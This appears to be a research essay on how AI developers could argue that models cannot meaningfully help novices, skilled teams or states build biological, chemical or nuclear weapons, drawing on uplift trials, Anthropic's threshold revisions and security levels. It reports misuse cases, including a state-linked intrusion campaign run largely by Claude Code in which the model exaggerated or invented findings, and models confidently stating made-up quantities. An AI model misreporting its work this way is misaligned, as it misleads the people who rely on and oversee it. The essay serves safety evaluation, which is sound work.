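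A 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success raises the success rate by a smaller factor. It would raise a success rate of 10 percent with the internet alone to 34 percent with a model, and a rate of 50 percent to 82 percent. In the laboratory trial, the same increase would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 25 percent, or 19 of the 77 people in the model group, but only four finished. The tasks and models differed, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

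One reason for the gap is that a novice can hand in a protocol the model wrote, so the score may reflect little besides the model's ability. In a laboratory the novice also has to carry out the instructions, and a single mistake can ruin days of work. Some of what the novice needs to know is easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

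Many people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the cloning task, in which participants first had to choose which pieces of DNA to join, a step they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them went on to succeed. That suggests about four in five failed because of poor laboratory skills. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the physical stage could have been as high as 41 percent.

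Rodriguez and colleagues traced much of this to incorrect advice from the models. The 41 percent may be too optimistic, because the people who noticed the bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But lack of manual skill can't account for most of the failures in this task.

The reason novices failed affects how long the trial's result remains useful. A better model might not help them much if they lacked manual skill, but it would remove the problem if they failed because of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. They also found that the older models performed much worse on badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. A developer releasing a model at the end of 2026 therefore can't rely on the low completion rate from 2025.

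The AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture, the only task for which they checked. Even a clear link wouldn't prove much about whether heavier use causes success, since determined people may both ask more questions and work harder.

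### What the safety case has to prove about novices

A developer who chooses this view first has to decide whether to claim that novices fail or that the model adds little to what they can do. The claim that no novice can complete the work is already false for the workflow in the 2025 trial, because nine people completed it. Four of the 77 people who used a model succeeded, so the developer could say with 95 percent confidence only that the average success rate with a model is below about 12 percent. To claim that no novice could make a real weapon, the developer would have to show that making one is much harder than completing the trial's workflow. There is some basis for this, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and let people do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

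If the claim is about uplift, the developer has to say how much uplift is acceptable. Harm may not rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which a model made novices five times as successful. They thought such a finding would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

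The participants have to resemble the attackers in the threat model, both in skill and in determination. Goemans and colleagues regard a mismatch as one of the main weaknesses of human trials. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. But a person planning an attack would also study in the evenings, which the trial's rules forbade. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, but they can offer large bonuses for success, give more weight to the most persistent participants than to the average, and train people better. Participants in this trial had four hours of general instruction in using AI, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), warns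 that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn to use them.

A trial also can't show inability if the model refuses to answer. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. A model may still have learned during training to refuse certain requests. This matters less when the tasks are ordinary biology, but the closer the proxy task is to weapons work, the more effort the developer has to put into removing refusals.

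The trial also limited participants to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. Someone who worked full-time for a year would have roughly 12 times as long. If Jia and colleagues are right that people need weeks to months to learn to run a protocol reliably, the trial ended about when many participants would have become competent. Participants also couldn't post questions on forums or email anyone for advice. A developer can either extend the trial or state the time limit in the claim, but a claim that covers only attackers who stop after 156 hours would reassure few people.

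Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests of each new model in between. That implies an expiry date of about six months, or sooner if someone builds a tool that makes the model easier for novices to use. METR adds that this plan is suitable only when a developer can at least partly reverse the release, for instance by tightening safeguards after a bad result. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, so its claim would have to allow from the start for every later improvement in tools and in people's skill at using them.

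### Internet access or last year's models

The trial's result also depends on what the comparison group may use. Hong and colleagues let theirs use the internet but not AI, the same baseline as in the template from Goemans and colleagues. Comparing against this baseline measures everything AI adds to a novice's ability, but the baseline is increasingly unrealistic because a novice denied the new model can use an older one.

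Researchers studying software engineering have encountered the same problem. Many engineers now rely on AI so much that they work more slowly without it than engineers did before they had it. A comparison group working without AI may therefore do unusually badly, which would make the new model look more useful than it is. One proposed solution is "cyborg evals", in which people using the current generation of models compete with people using the next. For novices, this would mean giving the comparison group last year's best model.

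The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial of roughly this kind. Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus using either a pre-release version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, without telling them which they had. It wanted to know the marginal risk of releasing Beam, meaning the risk Beam would add to what was already available. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

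Marginal risk is relevant to whether a release should go ahead, but it is a poor basis for an inability claim. Suppose 6 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15 percent with last year's model and 18 percent with the new one. Success with the new model is three times as likely as with the internet alone, but only 1.2 times as likely as with last year's model. The comparison with last year's model might support an argument that withholding the new one would achieve little. It can't support the claim that the new model is unable to help novices, because a dangerous model is just as capable when another came before it. A series of such comparisons also allows the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

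The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. A trial needs about 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 6 to 18 percent at the usual significance level, and about 2,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 15 to 18 percent. A cyborg eval that developers can afford would usually find no significant difference between one model and the next, even if the models were steadily becoming more dangerous.

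An inability claim should therefore rest mainly on a comparison between novices using the model and novices using only the internet. A third group using last year's model would show how much of the gain is new, and might indicate how much the lack of familiar tools holds back the internet group. Developers could also compare later results with the 6.6 percent from 2025, when fewer people may have depended on AI, if the tasks, time limit and type of participant stay the same.

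## The view that the claim should cover skilled groups steering the model

Skilled people may gain the most from a model because they know enough to use its good suggestions and ignore its bad ones, but a trial with novices leaves them out. On this view, a developer may claim inability only if a skilled group would still fail with the model's help. This is harder to show than that novices would fail.

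### What experts can add to a model

Expected harm depends on both the number of attacks and how destructive they are, so skilled groups could account for more of it even though novices outnumber experts. Suppose a model leads to three additional attacks by novices, each using a copy of a known weapon and killing 1,000 people. Suppose it also raises one skilled group's chance of creating a new weapon that would kill a million people from 1 percent to 3 percent. Helping the novices adds 3,000 expected deaths, and helping the group adds 20,000. These figures are invented, and the comparison would reverse if the new weapon killed fewer than 150,000 people. But if the worst attacks require expertise, a safety case limited to novices leaves out much of the risk.

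Besides correcting a model's errors, experts can choose among its ideas. Suppose a model suggests ten solutions to a problem, each with a 10 percent chance of working. A novice who picks one at random has a 10 percent chance of success. An expert who can recognize a workable solution has a 65 percent chance, the chance that at least one of the ten works. This assumes the ideas are independent. If the model gives the same idea ten times in different words, the expert's chance is also 10 percent.

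Skilled users are already a practical concern. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic also caught state-backed research groups. Much biological research has both peaceful and harmful uses, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they involve trained scientists, whom a safety case about novices would not cover.

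### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, assesses in unusual detail what a model could do for a skilled group. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known types of weapon. Anthropic can't rule out that Mythos 5 has reached CB-1 and applies safeguards as if it had, so it makes no inability claim about these people.

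The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. (Anthropic has revised this threshold, as its *Risk Report* (2026) notes.) The team may already include good scientists, and the model may help them a great deal without crossing the threshold if they would still need such a specialist.

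### The tabletop exercise

To test this directly, Anthropic held a tabletop exercise, which involved planning but no laboratory work. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered version of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast or the fungus that causes it. The other three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours, and independent experts graded the plans.

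Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams worked for 16 hours, or two working days, which is roughly 20 to 48 times as fast. Anthropic considered this the strongest evidence from any single test that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2.

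If the two kinds of team were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that they did better. But even if generalists only matched the specialists, the model may have made up for what they didn't know.

A bigger problem is that no team worked without the model. Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 canceled out the specialists' advantage, which assumes they would have had one without it. That is a reasonable assumption about world-leading experts on the disease, but wide reading and clear writing may matter more than deep knowledge in a two-day planning exercise. The figure of 40 to 95 days is also the graders' estimate, since nobody wrote such a plan without AI.

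### Trials closer to weapons work

Anthropic's second trial had five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. They used an early version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards to develop scenarios with catastrophic potential. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, and the least in acquiring and producing an agent. All five chose the same general class of agent, and reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

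This is weak evidence that such teams would fail. If five teams out of five fail, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below 45 percent. A real group could also spend months closing the gaps. The uplift ratings are hard to interpret because they came from the teams themselves, who could only guess how they would have done without the model.

All five teams made the same choice, which may be more informative. It suggests that the model doesn't offer a skilled group many different ideas to choose from, though the teams might have made the same choice without it.

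The chemistry trial compared seven chemists with doctorates who used the model with three who used only the internet, each working alone. Anthropic calls them non-experts, presumably because they had no background in chemical weapons, but they were far from novices. Those with the model mostly reported moderate uplift and thought it had made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic found significant uplift over the internet group, but with only three people in that group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the comparison considerably. The plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and faced problems of scale that the model couldn't solve.

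Participants in the chemistry tests, including specialist red-teamers, noticed that the model made arithmetic errors. It stated quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and the only way to tell the difference was to recalculate them. This takes little time for users who know how, but other users may base a whole plan on an invented number. Anthropic also found that the model was more capable in chemistry when its users had more expertise. Both findings support the argument that a test without experts understates what a model can contribute.

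### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It gave two main reasons. The model reliably combined and extended published work but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It accepted whatever framing the user supplied, carried out plans even after finding flaws in them, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

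Anthropic also had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's biological designs would work, and it gave less weight to impressive test scores because models tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks. In one such task, designing RNA sequences, one of the model's eight attempts beat the best result from 57 skilled people. Anthropic treats this kind of result as an early indicator of the ability to design new sequences, which would be only one part of making a weapon.

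The model's difficulty producing new ideas is a good reason to think it can't replace a world-leading specialist, since original ideas are much of what these specialists contribute. Its poor judgment is a weaker reason, because a team with several good scientists can supply its own judgment, reject an overcomplicated design and insist on a realistic schedule. Anthropic's reviewers did this repeatedly when they made the model revise or withdraw optimistic plans.

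Anthropic's last reason is that a model's performance depends on the user's skill. In its experience, getting a model's best scientific performance takes substantial expertise in both science and language models and, often, repeated attempts. Performance dropped quickly when people steered the model badly. Anthropic therefore doubts that its test results would carry over to ordinary use.

That is reassuring about novices but much less so about skilled groups. A skilled group already has scientists, and it can probably hire or train someone to work with language models more easily than it can recruit one of the world's leading specialists. The need for expertise would protect against such a group only if steering the model well required the knowledge the group lacked. In the tabletop exercise, general microbiologists got excellent results without the specialists' knowledge.

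Anthropic's verdict also doesn't rule out that Mythos 5 could help a skilled group. The company thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In a post about safeguards for Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, Anthropic wrote that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company therefore restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology and planned to give only vetted users access to the full capabilities. For skilled groups, as for novices, the case for release thus depends mainly on safeguards.

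### How later models changed the judgment

In September 2026 Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, two of which had specialists in plant disease. This time the specialists scored slightly higher. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which helped run the exercise, concluded that the model had largely closed the expertise gap between generalists and specialists. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details, such as a tradeoff between resistance genes the model hadn't mentioned. The two exercises involved only 11 teams, too few to establish which kind of team does better with the model, but they suggest that the difference on this task is small.

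Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields, 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant it was comparable to a world-leading expert. The median in biology was 2. Two chemists thought the model was about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The scale is useful because it distinguishes saving an expert's time from supplying rare expertise. But the disagreement among the chemists suggests that the score depends heavily on who uses the model and for what.

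Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported a paper's findings, an error that only someone familiar with the field would catch. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into later work. Better tools and prompts reduced some of these problems, but the model still lacked new ideas even after persistent effort. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold and kept the additional biology safeguards. The experts used an early version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's, so the test may have understated what a group with the finished model could do.

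The judgment was the same for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of another team exercise. Its two scenarios, with 16 participants each, concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The 72.5 days for Mythos 5 came from a different task, so the lower figure for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mean the newer model is less useful.

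A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. These low scores are a better argument for inability than anything in the June exercise. However, some teams had trouble with the software around the model, and a skilled group could fix those problems.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic could easily address the first complaint. If it had said beforehand that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 from any team without a specialist would count as crossing CB-2, readers could check the verdict themselves instead of having to trust Anthropic's judgment of what the results mean.

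### An example from cryptography

One expert working with a model has already produced a new result in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, measured in bits. Each bit lost halves an attacker's work, so losing half the bits makes an attack enormously easier. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so the attack did no harm and kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

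This result makes it harder to argue that models can only recombine what is already known. But a computer can check a mathematical attack, so the model could try many ideas in cryptography and quickly discard the ones that failed. Biological designs have to be tested in a laboratory, so a model may well be able to find a new attack on a signature scheme while still having few workable new ideas in biology.

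The attacker in the worked example from Goemans and colleagues has only $1,000, a hundredth of what the HAWK work cost. A safety case for that attacker could be correct without covering a small team with a research budget. HAWK is a single success, though, and without comparable runs in which the model or the researcher worked alone, nobody can say how much the researcher's steering contributed.

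In some scientific work, the human contribution is already small. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described a scientific model that Mythos 5 had trained "with only high-level human input". That model outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. If skilled groups need to steer less and less, their results will move closer to those of autonomous runs, and the need for expertise will offer less protection.

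### Speeding experts up and replacing one

A safety case about skilled groups has to distinguish between a model that helps experts work faster and a model that fills in for an expert the group doesn't have. Suppose a project needs a plan that scores at least 60 out of 100. The table gives invented scores for two kinds of team, each working without a model and with each of two models.

| Team | No model | Model that only speeds up work | Model that replaces the specialist |
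|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| Team with a specialist | 60 | 80 | 80 |

Both models help everyone, but only the second lets generalists reach 60. To detect this, evaluators have to compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't. If every team has the model, as in Anthropic's rice exercises, specialists may still score higher (80 to 65 in the table) even though generalists no longer need them. The specialists' narrow lead with Mythos 5.1 therefore doesn't rule out that generalists with the model could replace them on that task. Evaluators also need to test generalists without the model, to confirm that the task requires a specialist when no model is available.

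Faster planning matters less when planning is only part of the work. If a project needs 72 days of planning and 300 days in the laboratory, cutting the planning to 2 days shortens the whole project by only about a fifth. Anthropic's protein-design experts reported working about ten times as fast on parts of drug design, according to R&D World, but the whole process would speed up that much only if every other part did too.

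Acceleration can still be harmful even if a developer correctly claims that the model can't replace a specialist. Suppose a group has time for one attempt before the police find it, with a 5 percent chance of success. If a model lets the group make three independent attempts in the same period, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 14 percent. The safety case therefore also needs a limit on how much the model may improve the chances of groups that already have the experts they need.

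### Recruiting experts and recording their help

The developer first has to recruit people at least as able as those in its threat model. The Mythos 5 tests suggest that what people get from a model also depends on how well they steer it, so a doctorate is not enough evidence of ability. Anthropic sensibly pairs scientists with experts in language models, since few people are excellent at both. The developer should also let each team practice with the model before the test. Sixteen hours is very little compared with the months a serious group could spend.

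When experts steer the model, someone has to record what they did. If a biologist with a model writes an excellent plan, the plan alone doesn't show which of them supplied the main idea. A useful record would list each time a person proposed an approach, rejected one of the model's ideas, corrected an error or did a step for the model. Reviewers could then judge which of these contributions a less expert group could have made. The model may have replaced the specialist on a task if the specialist mostly fixed spelling and software problems, but it hasn't if the specialist supplied even one essential correction that no generalist team found.

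The evaluators can check that judgment by running the task again with less help. For example, they could tell the expert to answer only the model's direct questions, then replace the expert with a generalist, and then leave the model to work alone. The point where the plans stop being feasible shows roughly how much expertise the group needs. This requires several teams or several comparable tasks, because people repeating the same task would remember the solution and make the model look more capable than it is.

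These tests are expensive, and few qualified people are available. Critics have already objected to the small size of Anthropic's trials, but testing for replacement requires four groups, and putting ten teams in each would take 40 teams, half of them with specialists. A developer could save money by running the full comparison on one harmless task and using smaller tests to check whether the pattern holds elsewhere, but it would then have to argue that the harmless task requires the same kind of expertise as the dangerous one. Planning how to protect rice is a plausible substitute for some parts of weapons design, but it doesn't show whether a team could produce or deliver a weapon.

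### Whether a developer could ever make this claim

Critics of this view can object that almost any useful tool helps experts. Search engines and statistics software save scientists a lot of time, and nobody asks their makers to prove them useless to a weapons program. If a little help is enough to rule out an inability claim, no developer of a useful model could make such a claim, and it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

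The objection defeats the claim that a model gives experts no help, but not a claim with a stated limit, such as that no group without a world-leading specialist could make a novel weapon with the model, or that the model would not double any skilled group's chance of success. Developers can make the first of these limited claims about some models. Anthropic's remark that the judgment on Mythos 5 was much less clear than before implies that earlier models fell more clearly below the threshold. The same claim easily holds for a search engine, which may save a specialist time but doesn't do the specialist's work.

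A limit on acceleration is harder to support because it requires an estimate of how likely a skilled group is to succeed without the model. Very few groups have tried, so the estimate would depend mostly on expert opinion. Evaluators can measure how much faster experts complete harmless tasks with the model, but they then have to guess how much that speed would improve an attack's chances of success. Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 could materially increase a team's chances was a guess of this kind and included no numerical estimate.

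Inability is only one possible ground for a safety case, but the objection also seems to assume that developers should be able to claim it for any model worth releasing. If a model is so useful to biologists that its developer can't rule out serious help to a skilled group, the developer should say so and show that its safeguards would stop the group from getting that help. Restrictions on advanced biology also hinder researchers developing medicines. Vetted access reduces this problem, but the developer then has to show that a skilled group couldn't pass the vetting, which is difficult when its members may be real scientists with laboratories.

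## Whether an inability claim can cover state programs

A state program could probably do more damage with a capable model than any private group could. Evaluators also know the least about state programs, which are the attackers most likely to succeed without a model. A developer can include states in its inability claim, exclude them, or argue separately that states won't get unrestricted use of the model.

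### The case for including states

States can act on a model's advice better than anyone else. A weapon design that is useless to someone without a laboratory could be valuable to a government institute with hundreds of staff, which can test a dozen of the model's ideas and keep the one that works. An inability claim that excludes such users therefore doesn't cover some of the worst possible outcomes.

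Some governments can succeed without a model, so a developer whose inability claim covers states has to make a claim about uplift instead of an absolute one. For example, it could claim that the model would not double any state's chance of success or the number of attacks that state can carry out.

State-linked groups already use commercial models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to proceed to the next stage. The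 model sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, so someone had to check them.

If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work and their time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The true gain was probably smaller. Anthropic could see what the model did on its own systems but not what the operators did elsewhere, so it may have underestimated the human share.

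Even so, the group seems to have used the model mainly for labor. The operators knew enough to direct an intrusion, and they relied mostly on freely available tools. Testing whether the model can replace a rare expert would miss this kind of help, and so would limiting the chance of success per attempt. A developer's inability claim would have to include a limit on how many operations a team of a given size can run with the model. Evaluators could estimate that number by timing professional security testers on practice networks, with and without the model.

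### The problem of secret training data

Professional testers can imitate a state's skills, but they don't have its secret data. Inability arguments depend on the assumption that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability a model has. Goemans and colleagues describe one way this assumption could fail: a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. A model that still fails after the evaluators' fine-tuning might therefore succeed after a state's.

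A failed test is therefore weaker evidence about what states could do with a model than about what other attackers could do. Suppose evaluators start with a 30 percent estimate that the model could do a dangerous task with the right training. If their fine-tuning would reveal this ability nine times out of ten, a failed test lowers the estimate to about 4 percent. If their data is much worse than a state's, and their fine-tuning would reveal the ability only four times out of ten, a failed test lowers the estimate only to about 20 percent.

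Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a model could improve somewhat in a state's hands and still not be dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be, because that depends on data nobody outside the state's program has seen. A developer could fine-tune the model on a tenth of its own data, then half, then all of it, and check whether the score is still rising. If the score has leveled off, more data of the same kind probably wouldn't raise it much. But a state's data might describe methods that appear nowhere in the developer's.

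Secrecy can also affect the choice of threat models. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep attack methods secret for national security reasons, so a developer may never think to test for them. They recommend that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. A government evaluator could go further by fine-tuning the model on classified data and telling the developer only whether the model passed. This would help, but it would cover only one government's secrets, and an agency that uses the same methods itself may not want to reveal which ones matter.

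Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, did not address this problem. It had a threshold for helping state programs, but it required tests to account only for "widely accessible" ways of improving a model, which Anthropic defined as techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state program may have both, so Anthropic could have done all the required testing without learning how the model would perform after a state had fine-tuned it.

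### The case for excluding states

If evaluators can't reproduce what a state would do, leaving states out of the claim may be more honest. Supporters can add that a model offers little to a government that already employs leading scientists. Governments also restrain one another through treaties, inspections and the threat of retaliation, which do much less to stop a lone attacker.

Anthropic used the argument about small added benefit in the same 2025 policy when deciding which thieves its security measures had to stop. The measures covered criminals, terrorists and states using broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The reason was that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That is itself an inability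 claim about states, so a developer who excludes them for this reason still has to show that the model adds little.

Recent evidence makes an inability claim about state programs harder to support. In April 2026 Anthropic reported tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings. But experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic concluded that the model was a powerful multiplier of existing capabilities. The experts might have done as well without the model, so this is weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic also said it was uncertain how much the model might accelerate weapons development by people who already had expertise, and a developer with that uncertainty can't assume the acceleration is small.

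Treating all states alike is also misleading. A wealthy government with a long-established weapons program may need no help from a model. A smaller one with a modern laboratory and several good biologists, but no specialist in the relevant field, could benefit a great deal.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this answer. Governments can restrict access to the necessary material, so a developer could easily support a claim that no novice or private group would build a bomb with its model. But that claim would be nearly irrelevant, because only states are close enough to a weapon for a model's help to matter much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) credit a robust nonproliferation regime with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. They describe an arms race between technologies that enable proliferation and technologies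 that help detect it, and warn that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the enabling technologies.

Their concern with detection suggests that a model could help a nuclear program without teaching its physicists anything. Suppose a secret program takes five years and has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year. Its chance of staying hidden until the end is about 33 percent. If AI shortened the work to four years and reduced the yearly chance of discovery to 15 percent, that chance would rise to 52 percent. These figures are invented, and AI may help inspectors at least as much as it helps the program. But a developer who tests only whether the model supplies weapons knowledge would miss this effect.

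### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's upper threshold for weapons once mentioned state programs but no longer does. In October 2024, the company was still working on this threshold, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not include one. The table shows the three wordings since then.

| In force from | Kind of help that crosses the threshold | What a developer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
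| March 2025 | Substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Junior PhD biologists with the model can't approximate a world-class, state-backed team |
| February 2026 | Significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | The model gives such teams no significant help toward weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | A well-resourced team with the model would still have to recruit a world-leading specialist |

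The 2025 wording combined two tests. The threshold concerned help to a state program, and one of its examples was substantially accelerating existing processes. But in practice, Anthropic defined it as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state team. Under that definition, the users are junior scientists, and the state team is the benchmark. A model that let an existing state program finish in half the time would seem to cross the original threshold but not meet the working definition. The definition is also hard to test because evaluators would have to know how well a secret program performs.

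Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the wording about expert-backed teams in February, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first to apply it, in April. In that card, Anthropic acknowledged that many models had already crossed the threshold if it is read very literally, since they make experts more productive. Anthropic had meant a much larger change, like having continuous access to a world-leading expert. It also noted that what it was measuring resembled the old benchmark of a state-backed team. Under the literal reading, a developer would have to prove that its model is of little use to experts, which is nearly impossible for a good scientific model.

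The May wording, which Anthropic applied to Mythos 5 in June, addresses this with a test of whether the model can replace someone the team lacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programs. The specialists it would need if only the best AI models of 2023 existed number perhaps in the hundreds. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, whereas the February wording required harm far beyond COVID-19. The May wording is also more specific about the help the model must provide.

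According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the May change as a clarification. That description is mostly fair for expert teams, since the company had already read the February wording similarly. The change since 2025 is larger for states. A program that already employs the necessary specialists doesn't have to recruit them, so the model can't cross the threshold by helping that program, however much it speeds up the work. A smaller program without such a specialist is still covered, whether or not a government pays for it.

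The two later versions also omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 threshold included. Anthropic lists weapons development under a separate threshold for models that automate research. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that the model would not significantly raise anyone's chance of causing a catastrophe, including a team working for a leading state. But Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research. A developer could therefore satisfy the chemical and biological thresholds without addressing whether its model would help a state build a nuclear weapon.

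### Keeping the model away from states

The remaining answer is to argue that states can't steal the model or use it without restrictions. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, because it depends on restrictions that might fail. It is attractive because the developer can examine its own security more easily than a foreign weapons program. It also weakens the defeater about secret data, because a state without a copy of the weights can't fine-tune the model in private.

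Security doesn't have to be perfect if the model adds only a little to what a state can do. Suppose a stolen copy would raise a program's chance of making a new weapon by 2 percentage points, and the developer wants to add no more than 0.1 points overall. The program's chance of getting the model can then be at most 5 percent. If the model would add 10 points, the limit falls to 1 percent. Security therefore makes an inability claim about states easier to support, but the developer still has to estimate how much the model would add.

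Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced and determined state actor "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities", for example by stealing the weights. It also thinks Mythos 5 could materially improve expert teams' chances of making a novel weapon. This undermines the reason Anthropic gave in 2025 for leaving determined states out of its security standard, which was that the model would not help them much.

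Anthropic added that it did not believe such actors were prioritizing these attempts, that the risk of access was no higher than for other models on the market, and that it was working on better protection. But states' priorities can change quickly once they learn how useful the model is, and an equal chance of theft doesn't mean equal risk if the stolen model is more capable. Anthropic judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) kept the rating at low, with substantial uncertainty.

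Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale for models that cross the novel-weapons threshold. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by leading state agencies, while level 5 is for their highest-priority operations. A developer at level 4 would therefore be only partly protected against a determined state. Anthropic recommends this level of security for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following the recommendation alone.

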